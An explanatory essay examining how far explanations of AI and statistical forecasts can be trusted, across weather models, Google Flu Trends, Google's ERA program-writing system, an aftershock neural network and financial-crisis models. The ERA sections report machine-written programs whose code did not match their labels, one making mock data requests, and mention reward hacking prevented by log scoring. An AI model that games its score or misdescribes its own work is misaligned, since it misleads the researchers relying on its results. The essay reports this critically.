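A model that had learned the physics of heat and wind should be able to forecast conditions more extreme than any it has seen. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that HRES, the leading European physics-based model, forecast record-breaking events better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the AI models forecast intensity less accurately the further an event exceeded the old record.

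Part of HRES's advantage on records comes from being a single run. Wessel and colleagues criticise this comparison, among others, because it sets a single run against AI models that predict an average, which mutes extremes. When a heat record occurred, HRES was above the average of the European centre's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the AI models have failed to learn the physics.

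When Wessel and colleagues used AI ensembles instead, the muting almost disappeared. Heat records in 2022 were 0.97 times as frequent as Google's WeatherNext 2 predicted three days ahead, but 1.48 times as frequent as the physics-based ensemble predicted. Averaging therefore looks like the better explanation for the muting of heat records.

Rainfall shows a similar pattern, but no one has tested it in the same way. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and another AI model predicted the location of rain from atmospheric rivers better than two American physics-based systems did. At longer lead times, though, the AI models underpredicted the heaviest rain.

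Even the results for heat give little evidence of how a network handles conditions that are new everywhere. Wessel and colleagues count a record when the temperature at one grid point exceeds the 1979–2017 maximum for that point, month and hour. Such a temperature may be common a few hundred kilometres away, and a network trained on data from there could apply what it learned.

Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by changing the training data. They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above. These versions could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, although they forecast general weather about as well as the original. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms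 there. FourCastNet could therefore transfer what it had learned between oceans but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

Even if GraphCast's cyclone feature responds to wind and pressure in a balanced way for storms like Ida, it may not do so for a storm stronger than any in the training data, so the same explanation of a forecast may not apply to both. The runaway case at γ = 0.5 may be an example, though the artificial push could also have caused it.

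### The search for new meteorology

Researchers have named only features of these models that match something meteorologists already knew about. The methods make this likely, because people can recognise and label only patterns they already know. Most of the 4,096 features in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder have no name. The two researchers hope that tracing how features affect one another will reveal new physical processes, but so far they have only changed one feature and recorded the result. Nobody has traced a GraphCast forecast from the input through a chain of features to the output.

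Zhang, Yu and colleagues come closer to dividing a model into working parts in *A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules*. They studied OceanCastNet, an ocean wave model whose activations fall into eight groups by design. They set one group at a time to zero in all 12 processing blocks and looked at how the average wave forecast changed. One group appeared to handle how waves grow in the wind, and another how they lose energy. Both processes are standard terms in the equations of existing wave models. The researchers report that more complicated processes were spread over several groups.

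Other scientists skip the forecasting network and fit equations directly to weather data. Eos' *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models* describes WSINDy, a method that recovered equations of atmospheric physics from a global set of observations. These equations are much easier to read than GraphCast's activations, but they too describe physics that people already knew.

If an AI weather model suggested something new, meteorologists could test it without waiting for the right weather. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a suitable experiment. It looks for small changes to the starting conditions that grow quickly in FuXi, an AI model, and then makes the same changes in WRF, a physics-based model. If a change grows in FuXi but not in WRF, the growth may be a quirk of the network, or WRF may be missing something. If it grows in both, forecasters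 have a reason to look for the same sensitivity in real storms.

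## Epidemic forecasts: readable code and revised data

Epidemiologists have no simulations as dependable as the physics-based ones meteorologists can use to test ideas about storms, partly because the spread of a disease depends on how people behave. They judge forecasts mainly by the patient counts reported afterwards, which health agencies may keep correcting for weeks.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate how much influenza there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google had its search data within about a day.

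The engineers started with 50 million common search queries and made no assumption about which ones had to do with flu. For each query, they fitted the formula

ln(*I* / (1 − *I*)) = *α* × ln(*Q* / (1 − *Q*)) + error

where *I* is the share of doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the query's share of all searches and *α* is a constant. They ranked the queries by how well the results matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. Then they combined the top 45, because that number gave the best match on data they had held back. Over a further 42 weeks that they had not used for any of these steps, the correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97.

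Searches about high school basketball reached the top 100, though not the final 45, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. A query that rises in winter will predict flu as long as flu comes in winter. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some will fit well without any connection to flu.

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 influenza strain, "swine flu," began to spread outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during the first wave. The model followed the larger second wave better but underestimated its size.

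To find out why, they rebuilt the estimates from one query or one category of queries at a time. Estimates from "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures, while those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were too low. Searches about such complications made up 48% of the model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. The explanation that people with flu look up their symptoms would therefore have been mostly unfaithful to the model, even though the formula was simple.

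Google introduced a new version in September 2009 that used about 160 queries and gave much more weight to symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but the engineers had used data from that wave to build it, so this was not a successful prediction.

The new version failed in the opposite direction. It was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), and during the 2012–13 season its estimate was more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232.

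Lazer and colleagues described the original version as part flu detector, part winter detector. For the later errors, they mainly suspected changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments closely tracked the model's errors, but this is only a correlation. A better test would have required the model's 45 queries, which Google had never published. They concluded that large new data sets should supplement traditional ones rather than replace them, and that developers should release enough for others to check their work. Some newer systems combine both kinds of data. The one described in *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks* (Garrido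 Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2025) uses Google searches together with official surveillance data.

### A system that writes forecasting programs

Google's more recent system for epidemic forecasting writes whole programs. Aygün and colleagues posted *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), gives a language model a task, a scoring rule and an existing program, and asks it to write a better one. ERA runs the new program on past data, scores it and adds it to a tree that records which program came from which. It then picks the next program to rewrite, choosing the one with the highest

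priority = rank score + *c* × (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*)

The rank score is higher for programs that forecast better. *V* is 1 plus the number of programs descended from the one being scored, *N* is the total of *V* over all *n* programs in the tree, and *c* is a constant, usually 1. The second term is larger for programs with few descendants, so ERA sometimes returns to one of these when rewriting the best program stops helping. Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs.

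The benchmark was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams of experts send it forecasts of new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. The Hub combines their forecasts into an ensemble, which is hard to beat.

ERA first rebuilt eight of the teams' models from short public descriptions. One model estimates how many people each patient infects and projects the epidemic from that. Another uses only past admissions from the same time of year, and a third uses a weighted sum of admissions from the last six weeks. For each pair of rebuilt models, a language model compared the two programs and explained how their principles differed. ERA then searched for a hybrid of the two, with that explanation in its instructions. Of 26 hybrids, 11 forecast better than both of the models they combined. ERA also wrote programs from ideas that two other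 Google AI tools had proposed.

Aygün and colleagues report that 14 strategies beat the Hub's ensemble: ten hybrids, three of the AI-proposed ideas and one rebuilt model. They tested each strategy on 624 forecasts, across three forecast dates in April 2025, four horizons and 52 jurisdictions.

### The weighted interval score

A forecast for the Hub consists of a median and 11 intervals of different widths, such as a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The weighted interval score (WIS) rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome and for having intervals that are narrow but still contain it:

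WIS = [½ |*y* − *m*| + Σ (*α*/2) × *S*] / (*K* + ½)

*S* = width of the interval + (2/*α*) × distance of *y* outside the interval

Here *y* is the outcome, *m* is the median and *K* is the number of intervals. Each interval has its own *α*, the probability that the outcome falls outside it (0.2 for an 80% interval). Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions and a single 80% interval from 90 to 110. If the outcome is 105, *S* is 20 and the WIS is (2.5 + 2) / 1.5 = 3. If the outcome is 130, *S* is 20 + 10 × 20 = 220 and the WIS is (15 + 22) / 1.5 = 24.7.

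The best hybrid combined the model of how many people each patient infects with the model of past seasons. Its average score in April 2025 was 11.63, against 12.85 for the Hub's ensemble (lower is better). The 624 forecasts come from three consecutive dates with four weekly horizons each, so they cover at most six different weeks and are weaker evidence than 624 independent forecasts would be. There were also about 50 strategies, so a few could have beaten the ensemble by luck. ERA's main model, Google Retrospective, scored 14.39 on the same dates, worse than the ensemble, although it beat the ensemble over the whole 2024–25 season.

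### What readable code can settle

Unlike a neural network such as GraphCast, ERA's output is a readable Python program, so an expert can check a description of it against the code line by line.

Aygün and colleagues did this for the COVID-19 strategies. Most of the programs followed their descriptions, but one did not. It was labeled a graph neural network, which passes information between linked locations, but it fitted decision trees to past counts. Another strategy was supposed to use genetic data from wastewater. The inspectors judged that it followed its description, but noted that it made mock requests for data. The only real data in the experiment were hospital admissions and population figures. Someone who read only the strategy's name could easily have cited wastewater as a driver of its forecasts, and that explanation would have been wrong.

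Reading the code is not always enough, because many of the hybrids call LightGBM, a library that fits a large collection of decision trees. The code shows that the trees receive last week's admissions and the seasonal average, but not how much the fitted trees depend on each. To measure that, researchers have to vary the inputs and see how the forecasts change, as they would with a neural network.

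A line-by-line check also doesn't explain why a program predicts well. Aygün and colleagues suggest that the best strategies start with historical averages and recent trends, then use more complex methods to improve the forecasts. Their evidence is that two simple models of this kind appear most often among the parents of the successful hybrids. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a separate test.

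ERA's work on a simulated zebrafish shows why. The researchers knew how the simulated brain worked, so they could check ERA's programs against it. When ERA searched freely, its programs used statistical shortcuts to predict neural activity. It recovered the real mechanisms only when the researchers supplied a wiring diagram of the brain. Google Research (2026) reports that the resulting circuits also worked for visual patterns that ERA had not been given. For an epidemic, the equivalent of a wiring diagram would be a record of who has contact with whom, which epidemiologists rarely have.

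Influenza data may also be too limited to favour one mechanism over another. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes a different program search for both the structure and the parameters of a flu model. The long-range signal that could have separated the structures was weak, and under careful scoring the search returned to the baseline model. The same method identified a structure on battery data. When many structures forecast flu about equally well, the best-scoring one is only weak evidence of how flu spreads.

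### Removing one component at a time

Suppose someone claims that the best hybrid forecasts well because it knows the usual course of a COVID-19 season. Researchers could test this by running four versions of the program on the same dates:

| Version | Infection model | Seasonal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | Yes | Yes |
| Without seasonal averages | Yes | No |
| Without infection model | No | Yes |
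| Neither | No | No |

They would refit the remaining parts each time and compare the scores. If removing the seasonal averages makes the forecasts much worse, the result is consistent with the claim. If it makes no difference, the averages may be useless, or the infection model may supply the same information. The last two rows help distinguish these cases by showing whether the averages improve the forecasts when the infection model is absent. As a control, the researchers could replace the seasonal averages with averages from randomly chosen weeks. Any improvement that remains after this change is not due to the season.

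Aygün and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a program for another task, removing technical differences between batches of single-cell data. They took out its components in various combinations and ran each version three times. One step, a correction called ComBat, was critical. Adding ComBat to the published method that the program had built on improved that method too, which makes the explanation more convincing.

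For COVID-19, the nearest equivalent to removing a component is comparing each hybrid with its parents. This is less informative because ERA rewrote the whole program when it made a hybrid. A hybrid may beat its parents because it combines two good ideas, or because the extra search improved something else.

### Counts that change after publication

Hospitals send some reports late and reclassify some patients, so the CDC's first figure for a week may differ a lot from its final one. A team forecasting live has only the first figure, but a retrospective test can use the final one by mistake, which is a form of leakage.

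Suppose a state first reports 80 admissions for last week, and late reports later raise the figure to 100. This week's final figure is 105. A very simple program forecasts that nothing will change, with an 80% interval of 10 on either side:

| Last week's count | Forecast | 80% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 80 | 70 to 90 | 19.7 |
| As later corrected | 100 | 90 to 110 | 3.0 |

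Both rows use the same program. But if the first row came from the Hub's live ensemble and the second from a new system's retrospective test, the new system would seem far better.

Aygün and colleagues used the data as it stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire 2024–25 season, and acknowledged that this ignored differences from the data forecasters had at the time. Their model's average WIS was 11% lower than the Hub ensemble's. They attributed the gain to better accuracy rather than statistical artefacts.

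Bracher and Funk (2026) disagree. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, they argue that leakage can explain virtually all of the improvement. Using forecasts that the Google team supplied, they sorted the season's cases by how much the last available count later changed. In this table, a relative WIS of 0.90 means Google's score was 10% better than the ensemble's.

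| Later change in the last count | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's model was no better than the ensemble where the count hardly changed, and its advantage was greatest where the first figures were revised most. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the total difference. In those nine cases, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and Google's was 88. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the difference, though the two groups may overlap. Counts from the holiday season are especially prone to revision.

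The sorting is strong evidence but not quite an experiment, because weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast, which would give a better program more room to improve on the ensemble. Without the most heavily revised group, Google's model still had a 7% advantage. That could come from real skill or from smaller revisions, including changes to earlier weeks that the sorting did not consider. Archives of old versions exist, so a more direct test would be to repeat the whole search and the forecasts on the data as first published. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that leakage produced most, and perhaps all, of the improvement.

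Bracher and Funk analyzed the season-long model, not the 14 strategies. But those strategies also had the benefit of the May 2025 data, so the same objection applies to the finding that they outperformed the ensemble.

Leakage can distort explanations too. When ERA compares programs on corrected counts, it will tend to favour those that rely heavily on the latest count, because that count is trustworthy in the corrected data. An analyst might then conclude that recent trends are the most important driver of hospital admissions. Removing the recent-trend component would worsen the scores and seem to confirm this, but a live forecaster might do better to rely less on the latest count. Researchers therefore need to test components on the data as first published.

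### A season of live forecasts

Prospective forecasts avoid this problem because nobody has the corrected counts yet. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) submitted live forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 US season. They combined many machine-written programs into an ensemble, and report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that it consistently matched or outperformed the CDC Hubs' own ensembles. A February forecast file from the CDC (2026) lists Google's flu ensemble among the competing models.

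Bracher and Funk accept this result and write that the system topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. In April 2026, before the trial's results came out, Google Research had more cautiously described the system as "at or near the top" for flu and COVID-19. Google had no public leaderboard for RSV and relied on internal analyses. Nicholas Reich, who runs the two public leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and a co-author of the trial. His involvement is a reason for outsiders to recalculate the rankings, though the forecasts were on record before the outcomes.

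The live success does not show that the 2024–25 claim was right. Bracher and Funk point out that Google had changed the method substantially, from choosing one program to combining several, and that models' relative performance varies a lot over time. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* also found that performance varied from season to season and that no type of model was consistently best, though ensembles generally did well. Google's system may have succeeded partly because it is an ensemble, so the result would be more convincing if it were repeated for another season or two.

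The Google team gave Bracher and Funk the data they needed, but does not seem to have answered their argument in print. In their August 2026 manuscript, Bracher and Funk promise a link to any reply, but the manuscript contains none. The preprint on the live trial dates from May, so the trial is not a reply.

Martinson and colleagues also ran retrospective experiments in which they changed parts of the search system. They report that scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, where a program gets a good score without forecasting well, and that an automated judge kept programs faithful to the scientific theories they were supposed to implement. These experiments show how to run the search, but not why a particular program forecasts flu well. To test prospectively how much a component contributes, the team could submit two versions of a program each week, one with the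 component and one without it, and compare their scores at the end of the season.

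## Aftershocks: a neural network matched by two parameters

Removing components from a forecasting program shows which ones the forecasts need. A more drastic test is to replace the whole model with a very simple one and see whether the forecasts get worse. In 2019, two seismologists ran this test on a neural network whose interpretation had been published in *Nature* as an insight into earthquake physics.

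A large earthquake, or mainshock, sets off many smaller aftershocks. Seismologists have good empirical rules for how large these get and how quickly they die away, but find it harder to predict where they will happen. The usual physical account starts from stress. When a fault slips, it deforms the rock around it, which brings some nearby faults closer to slipping and others further from it. The standard measure is the change in Coulomb failure stress:

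ΔCFS = Δτ + *μ* Δσ

Δτ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a nearby fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress that pulls them apart, and *μ* is a friction coefficient. Aftershocks should be more likely where ΔCFS is positive. Maps of ΔCFS typically show raised risk in lobes that extend from the ends of the ruptured fault, and "stress shadows" alongside it where aftershocks should be rare.

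### A network trained on stress

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used 118 mainshocks from around the world. They divided the rock within 100 km of each mainshock's fault, down to a depth of 50 km, into cells 5 km across. For every cell, they calculated the change in stress and recorded whether any aftershock happened there within a year. They trained a neural network on about three quarters of the mainshocks, with over 131,000 mainshock–aftershock pairs, and tested it on the rest, with more than 30,000 pairs.

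Six numbers describe the stress change in a cell. The network received their absolute values and the negatives of those values. It had six layers of 50 neurons and 13,451 adjustable parameters, and it output a score between 0 and 1 for each cell.

### The area under the curve

Turning such scores into warnings requires a threshold above which a cell is flagged. A low threshold catches most of the cells that will have aftershocks but also flags many that won't. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of aftershock cells flagged against the share of other cells flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cell without them. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

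Suppose two cells with aftershocks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three cells without aftershocks score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a cell that had aftershocks with one that didn't. The aftershock cell scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Squaring all the scores would leave the AUC the same, because only their order matters.

The network's AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the Coulomb measure. For the Coulomb measure, the researchers used whichever of four sign conventions worked best for each earthquake, which gave it one advantage in the comparison.

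When an event is rare, a forecaster can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. About 1.8% of the cells in the training data had aftershocks. In the test, 6% of the cells that the network flagged at a threshold of 0.5 had aftershocks, compared with 3% of those flagged using the Coulomb measure at its own threshold.

### From a map to a physical insight

To interpret the network, DeVries and colleagues applied it to an idealised earthquake, in which a 60-km fault slips sideways by one metre. The resulting map showed raised risk within about 10 km of the fault in every direction, with no stress shadows beside it. They compared this map with maps of 40 simpler quantities, after rescaling each quantity to run from 0 to 1. Three of them each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's map:

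| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Maximum change in shear stress | Half the difference between the largest and smallest stress changes along the three principal directions |
| Von Mises yield criterion | How strongly the stress change distorts the rock's shape, as opposed to squeezing it evenly |
| Sum of absolute values | The six stress numbers added up without their signs |

DeVries and colleagues concluded that they had identified physical quantities that "may control earthquake triggering". DeVries was more modest in AFP's *OK computer* (2018), calling the work "a motivating beginning" and saying that other factors also affect where aftershocks occur.

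The match is good evidence that these quantities summarise the network's output, at least for simple faults. But three quantities matched almost equally well, so the match could not single out one of them. The third, a sum, depends on which way the researchers draw their coordinate axes. Rotating the axes changes the sum without changing the rock, so the sum can't be what triggers an earthquake. It probably matched because, like many other quantities, it is large near the fault.

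### One neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single neuron:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*β*₀ + *β*₁ log₁₀ *x*)])

Here *x* is one stress quantity, such as the maximum change in shear stress, and the two *β*'s are the only parameters. They then tried a version with no stress in it at all, using the cell's distance from the rupture, *r*, and the average slip on the fault, *d*, both in metres:

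probability = 1 / (1 + exp[−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*)])

For a fault that slipped one metre, the formula gives an aftershock probability of 71% at 10 km and 33% at 50 km. These probabilities are much higher than the real rates because the training data contained about as many cells with aftershocks as without, but this doesn't affect the AUC. The formula ranks cells by *r*²/*d*, so a cell 20 km from a fault that slipped four metres scores the same as one 10 km from a fault that slipped one metre.

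| Forecast | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 |
| Maximum change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 |
| Von Mises criterion | 0 | 0.847 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| One neuron with a stress quantity | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron with distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The first four rows come from DeVries and colleagues' paper. The fifth follows from the second and third, because the one-neuron formula rises with *x* and so ranks the cells exactly as *x* does, whatever the values of its two parameters. Mignan and Broccardo add that DeVries and the same three colleagues, with one other researcher, had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from these stress quantities in 2017, without a neural network.

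The network's tiny lead over the stress quantities also depended on how the researchers set up the test. When they left out cells more than 5 km below the rupture, the network scored 0.833 and both stress quantities scored 0.838. When they kept only one reconstruction of the slip for each mainshock, the network scored higher in 18 of 20 runs, but the runs drew on the same set of earthquakes, so they are not independent.

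### Stress or distance

Distance works as a predictor because stress changes are greatest next to the rupture and fade further away. They also grow with the amount of slip. In a longer review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo argue that the choice of inputs left the network with little else to learn. If every stress change in a cell reversed sign, so would the Coulomb measure, but the network would receive the same absolute values and give the same output, so it could not use the sign of the stress to tell a stress shadow from a lobe. Its map therefore lacks shadows largely because of its inputs, and their absence is weak evidence about the Earth.

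The network's only inputs were stress changes, so an explanation in terms of stress is faithful to it. It is doubtful, though, to infer that stress drives real aftershocks. If stress and distance forecast aftershocks equally well, accurate forecasts are no reason to name stress as the driver. The earlier example of house prices and bank lending had the same problem, which also affects attribution among correlated inputs.

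As a control, DeVries and colleagues scattered the aftershock cells in each set of test data at random through the surrounding rock 5,000 times and checked whether the network scored better on the real locations. It usually did, but so would any forecast that favours cells near the fault. A stricter control would shuffle aftershocks only among cells at the same distance from the rupture. If a stress quantity still did better on the real locations, it would contain information that distance does not.

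There is some evidence that it does. *Improving empirical aftershock modeling* (Bach and Hainzl, 2012) compared combinations of models on three well-known Californian aftershock sequences. Including the geometry of the fault improved the forecasts most, but adding maps of stress change improved them further for aftershocks away from the fault.

### Leakage and the authors' replies

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, raised different objections in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He argued that the study suffered from leakage and that a six-layer network was unjustified when a simpler model was as accurate. The warning sign of leakage was that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. *Nature* declined to issue a correction on the grounds that DeVries and colleagues mainly wanted insight into the natural world and were less concerned with the algorithm's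 design.

DeVries and Meade, the paper's senior author, also told *Nature* that Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation, according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). They wrote that, as earthquake scientists, they had set out to gain insight into aftershock locations and had succeeded.

Test data could have leaked into training. DeVries and colleagues kept all reconstructions of the same mainshock together, in either the training set or the test set, but different mainshocks can share aftershocks. Their data include the 1999 Izmit and Düzce earthquakes in Turkey, which struck neighbouring stretches of fault three months apart. If one such earthquake was used for training and the other for testing, some of the same aftershocks would appear in both sets.

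But leakage can't account for much of the 0.849. The maximum change in shear stress scored 0.847 on the same test without any training, so it couldn't benefit from leaked information. Leakage also tends to raise a test score towards the training score, not above it. The test earthquakes may have been easier, and calculating the AUC of the shear stress measure on both sets would help check this. If that AUC is also higher on the test set, the gap is no sign of leakage.

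Another weakness in the authors' defence is that people took the stress explanation seriously because the network seemed to forecast so well. Whether it had beaten a simple model was therefore not a detail of algorithm design.

Meade's published reply to Mignan and Broccardo is stronger. As Synced quotes it, Meade wrote that the close match between the network and a simpler model was a core result of the original paper, described there in detail. This is true, since the paper reports both the 98% figure and the AUCs of the stress quantities. On this view, the network was a tool for finding the simple quantity. However, the abstract compares the network only with the Coulomb measure, which makes deep learning look like the source of the improvement. The match with a stress quantity also does not explain why forecasts based on distance are equally good.

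The version of the Coulomb measure that was tested may also have been a weak one. Mignan (2019) suggests in *Forecasting aftershocks* that the measure might reach about 0.85 if researchers assumed that the mainshock released all the stress in the region, but calls this speculation.

### The simplest model that forecasts as well

The case suggests a general test to run before interpreting a complex model:

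1. Find the simplest model that scores as well on the same cases, including models that use different inputs.
2. Compare the two models' forecasts case by case, since equal averages can hide disagreements.
3. Check whether the simple model supports the same explanation. If it suggests a different driver, look for cases where the two drivers come apart.

This takes little time and requires no access to the model's activations. It would have shown in 2018 that the network's accuracy was no evidence for stress over distance. Yet researchers often skip even the first step. Of the 77 studies of neural networks for earthquake prediction in Mignan and Broccardo's review, only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

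The test can mislead when the score is too coarse. Most cells in the aftershock data are far from the fault, so a model can get a good AUC mainly by separating near cells from distant ones. Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2021), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, also tested how well different measures estimated the number of aftershocks. The simple stress quantities did better than both the Coulomb measure and the distance-and-slip model. Although Mignan and Broccardo had fitted their formula only to whether aftershocks occurred, the result means that stress and distance tie on that question but not on how many aftershocks occur.

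A tie also doesn't show that the simpler model's explanation is correct. Distance cannot trigger an earthquake by itself, so it must stand in for something that weakens with distance, and stress is an obvious candidate. The 2021 conference talk *Spatial Clustering of Aftershocks Impacts the Performance of Physics-Based Earthquake Forecasting Models* considers how a real cause could fail to improve forecasts. Most aftershocks may occur where Coulomb stress rose, but they cluster so tightly that a statistical model can do just as well by forecasting new ones near earlier ones.

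A tie with a simple model also doesn't explain how the complex model works, as the orbit experiments showed. The one-neuron stress model is simple in that it has only two parameters, but someone first has to calculate the stress from a detailed reconstruction of the slip and assumptions about the rock.

### Aftershock forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks forecast when aftershocks will happen as well as where. Their main competitor is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of more. In its basic form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

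*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *K* exp[*α*(*m*ᵢ − *m*₀)] / (*t* − *t*ᵢ + *c*)^*p*

In this formula, *μ* is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, and *m*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the magnitude and time of each. *m*₀ is the smallest magnitude counted, and *K*, *α*, *c* and *p* are constants. With the values Mignan and Broccardo use in their review, an earthquake one magnitude larger directly triggers about eight times as many aftershocks, and the rate on day 10 is about a twelfth of the rate on day 1. Versions that forecast locations add a term that depends on distance from the earlier earthquakes.

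Machine-learned forecasts perform about as well as ETAS, according to the conference abstract *Deep Learning for Higher-Order Aftershock Forecasting in Near-Real-Time*. The abstract adds that they are harder to explain to the public, but could eventually use data other than earthquake catalogues.

Researchers now tend to choose stronger baselines. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) compares a new system, QuakeGen, with a version of ETAS fitted to each region. For global forecasts, where no standard version of ETAS exists, it uses another established statistical model as the baseline. A shared benchmark, EarthquakeNPP, supplies the regional settings. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) uses known statistical laws of earthquakes to guide the network.

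When a network forecasts aftershocks only as well as ETAS, researchers who want to learn something new from it should look first at the sequences where the two forecasts differ. In the other sequences, magnitude, time and distance may be enough to explain the network's predictions.

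## Financial crises: attributing a forecast to correlated indicators

In the aftershock dispute, stress and distance were so closely related that either could forecast where aftershocks would happen. Economists who forecast financial crises have the same problem with a dozen related indicators and only a few dozen past crises to learn from.

### Forty-nine crises

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, tried to forecast banking crises one or two years ahead. Their data cover 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. They left out the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, each crisis year and the four years after it, and years with missing data. That left 1,249 observations, each for one country in one year. Of these, 95 came one or two years before one of 49 crises.

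The models received 12 indicators. Ten describe the country, including the growth of credit (loans to households and businesses) relative to GDP, consumer prices, and the slope of the yield curve, which is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. The other two are the average credit growth and average slope in all other countries.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, the same measure as in the aftershock study:

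| Model | Random split | Trained on earlier years only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.813 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.789 |
| Single decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 |

The random split divided the observations into five parts, and each model forecast one part after training on the other four. The best model, extremely randomised trees, averages hundreds of decision trees whose branching rules are partly random. When set to catch 80% of the pre-crisis observations, it raised a false alarm in 18% of the others, compared with 31% for logistic regression. Because crises are so rare, even the 18% rate produces almost three false alarms for every correct one.

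A random split allows leakage, because crises often happen in many countries at once. A model trained on US data from 2006 can identify the same year in Swedish data from the two global indicators, which are nearly identical for every country. When Bluwstein and colleagues kept all observations from a year together in a side test, the AUC of extremely randomised trees fell to 0.765, a drop twice as large as the model's lead over logistic regression.

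The last column of the table avoids this problem because each model trained only on data at least two years older than the year it forecast. None of the differences between models in that column is statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that machine learning forecasts crises better than a standard regression, and it does not compare the models with human experts.

### Dividing up a forecast

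To find the drivers, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Imagine revealing the indicators to the model one at a time and noting how much the forecast changes at each step. The change depends on which indicators the model already has, so the method averages over every possible order:

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

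*φ*ⱼ is the Shapley value of indicator *j*, *n* is the number of indicators, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other indicators. The set contains |*S*| indicators, and *v*(*S*) is the model's forecast from those alone. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the indicators in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The Shapley values add up to the forecast minus the average forecast.

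For extremely randomised trees, the slope of the global yield curve accounted for 23% of the total attribution, global credit growth for 18%, and the domestic slope and domestic credit growth for 11% each. The forecast risk was highest when credit had grown fast and the yield curve was flat or inverted (short-term rates at or above long-term ones). Credit growth below about 3% a year made little difference. The two global indicators ranked highest in all five models the researchers examined this way, including logistic regression.

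Leakage may have inflated the global indicators' share, since those indicators identify the year. The researchers could check this by recalculating the Shapley values with each year's observations kept together.

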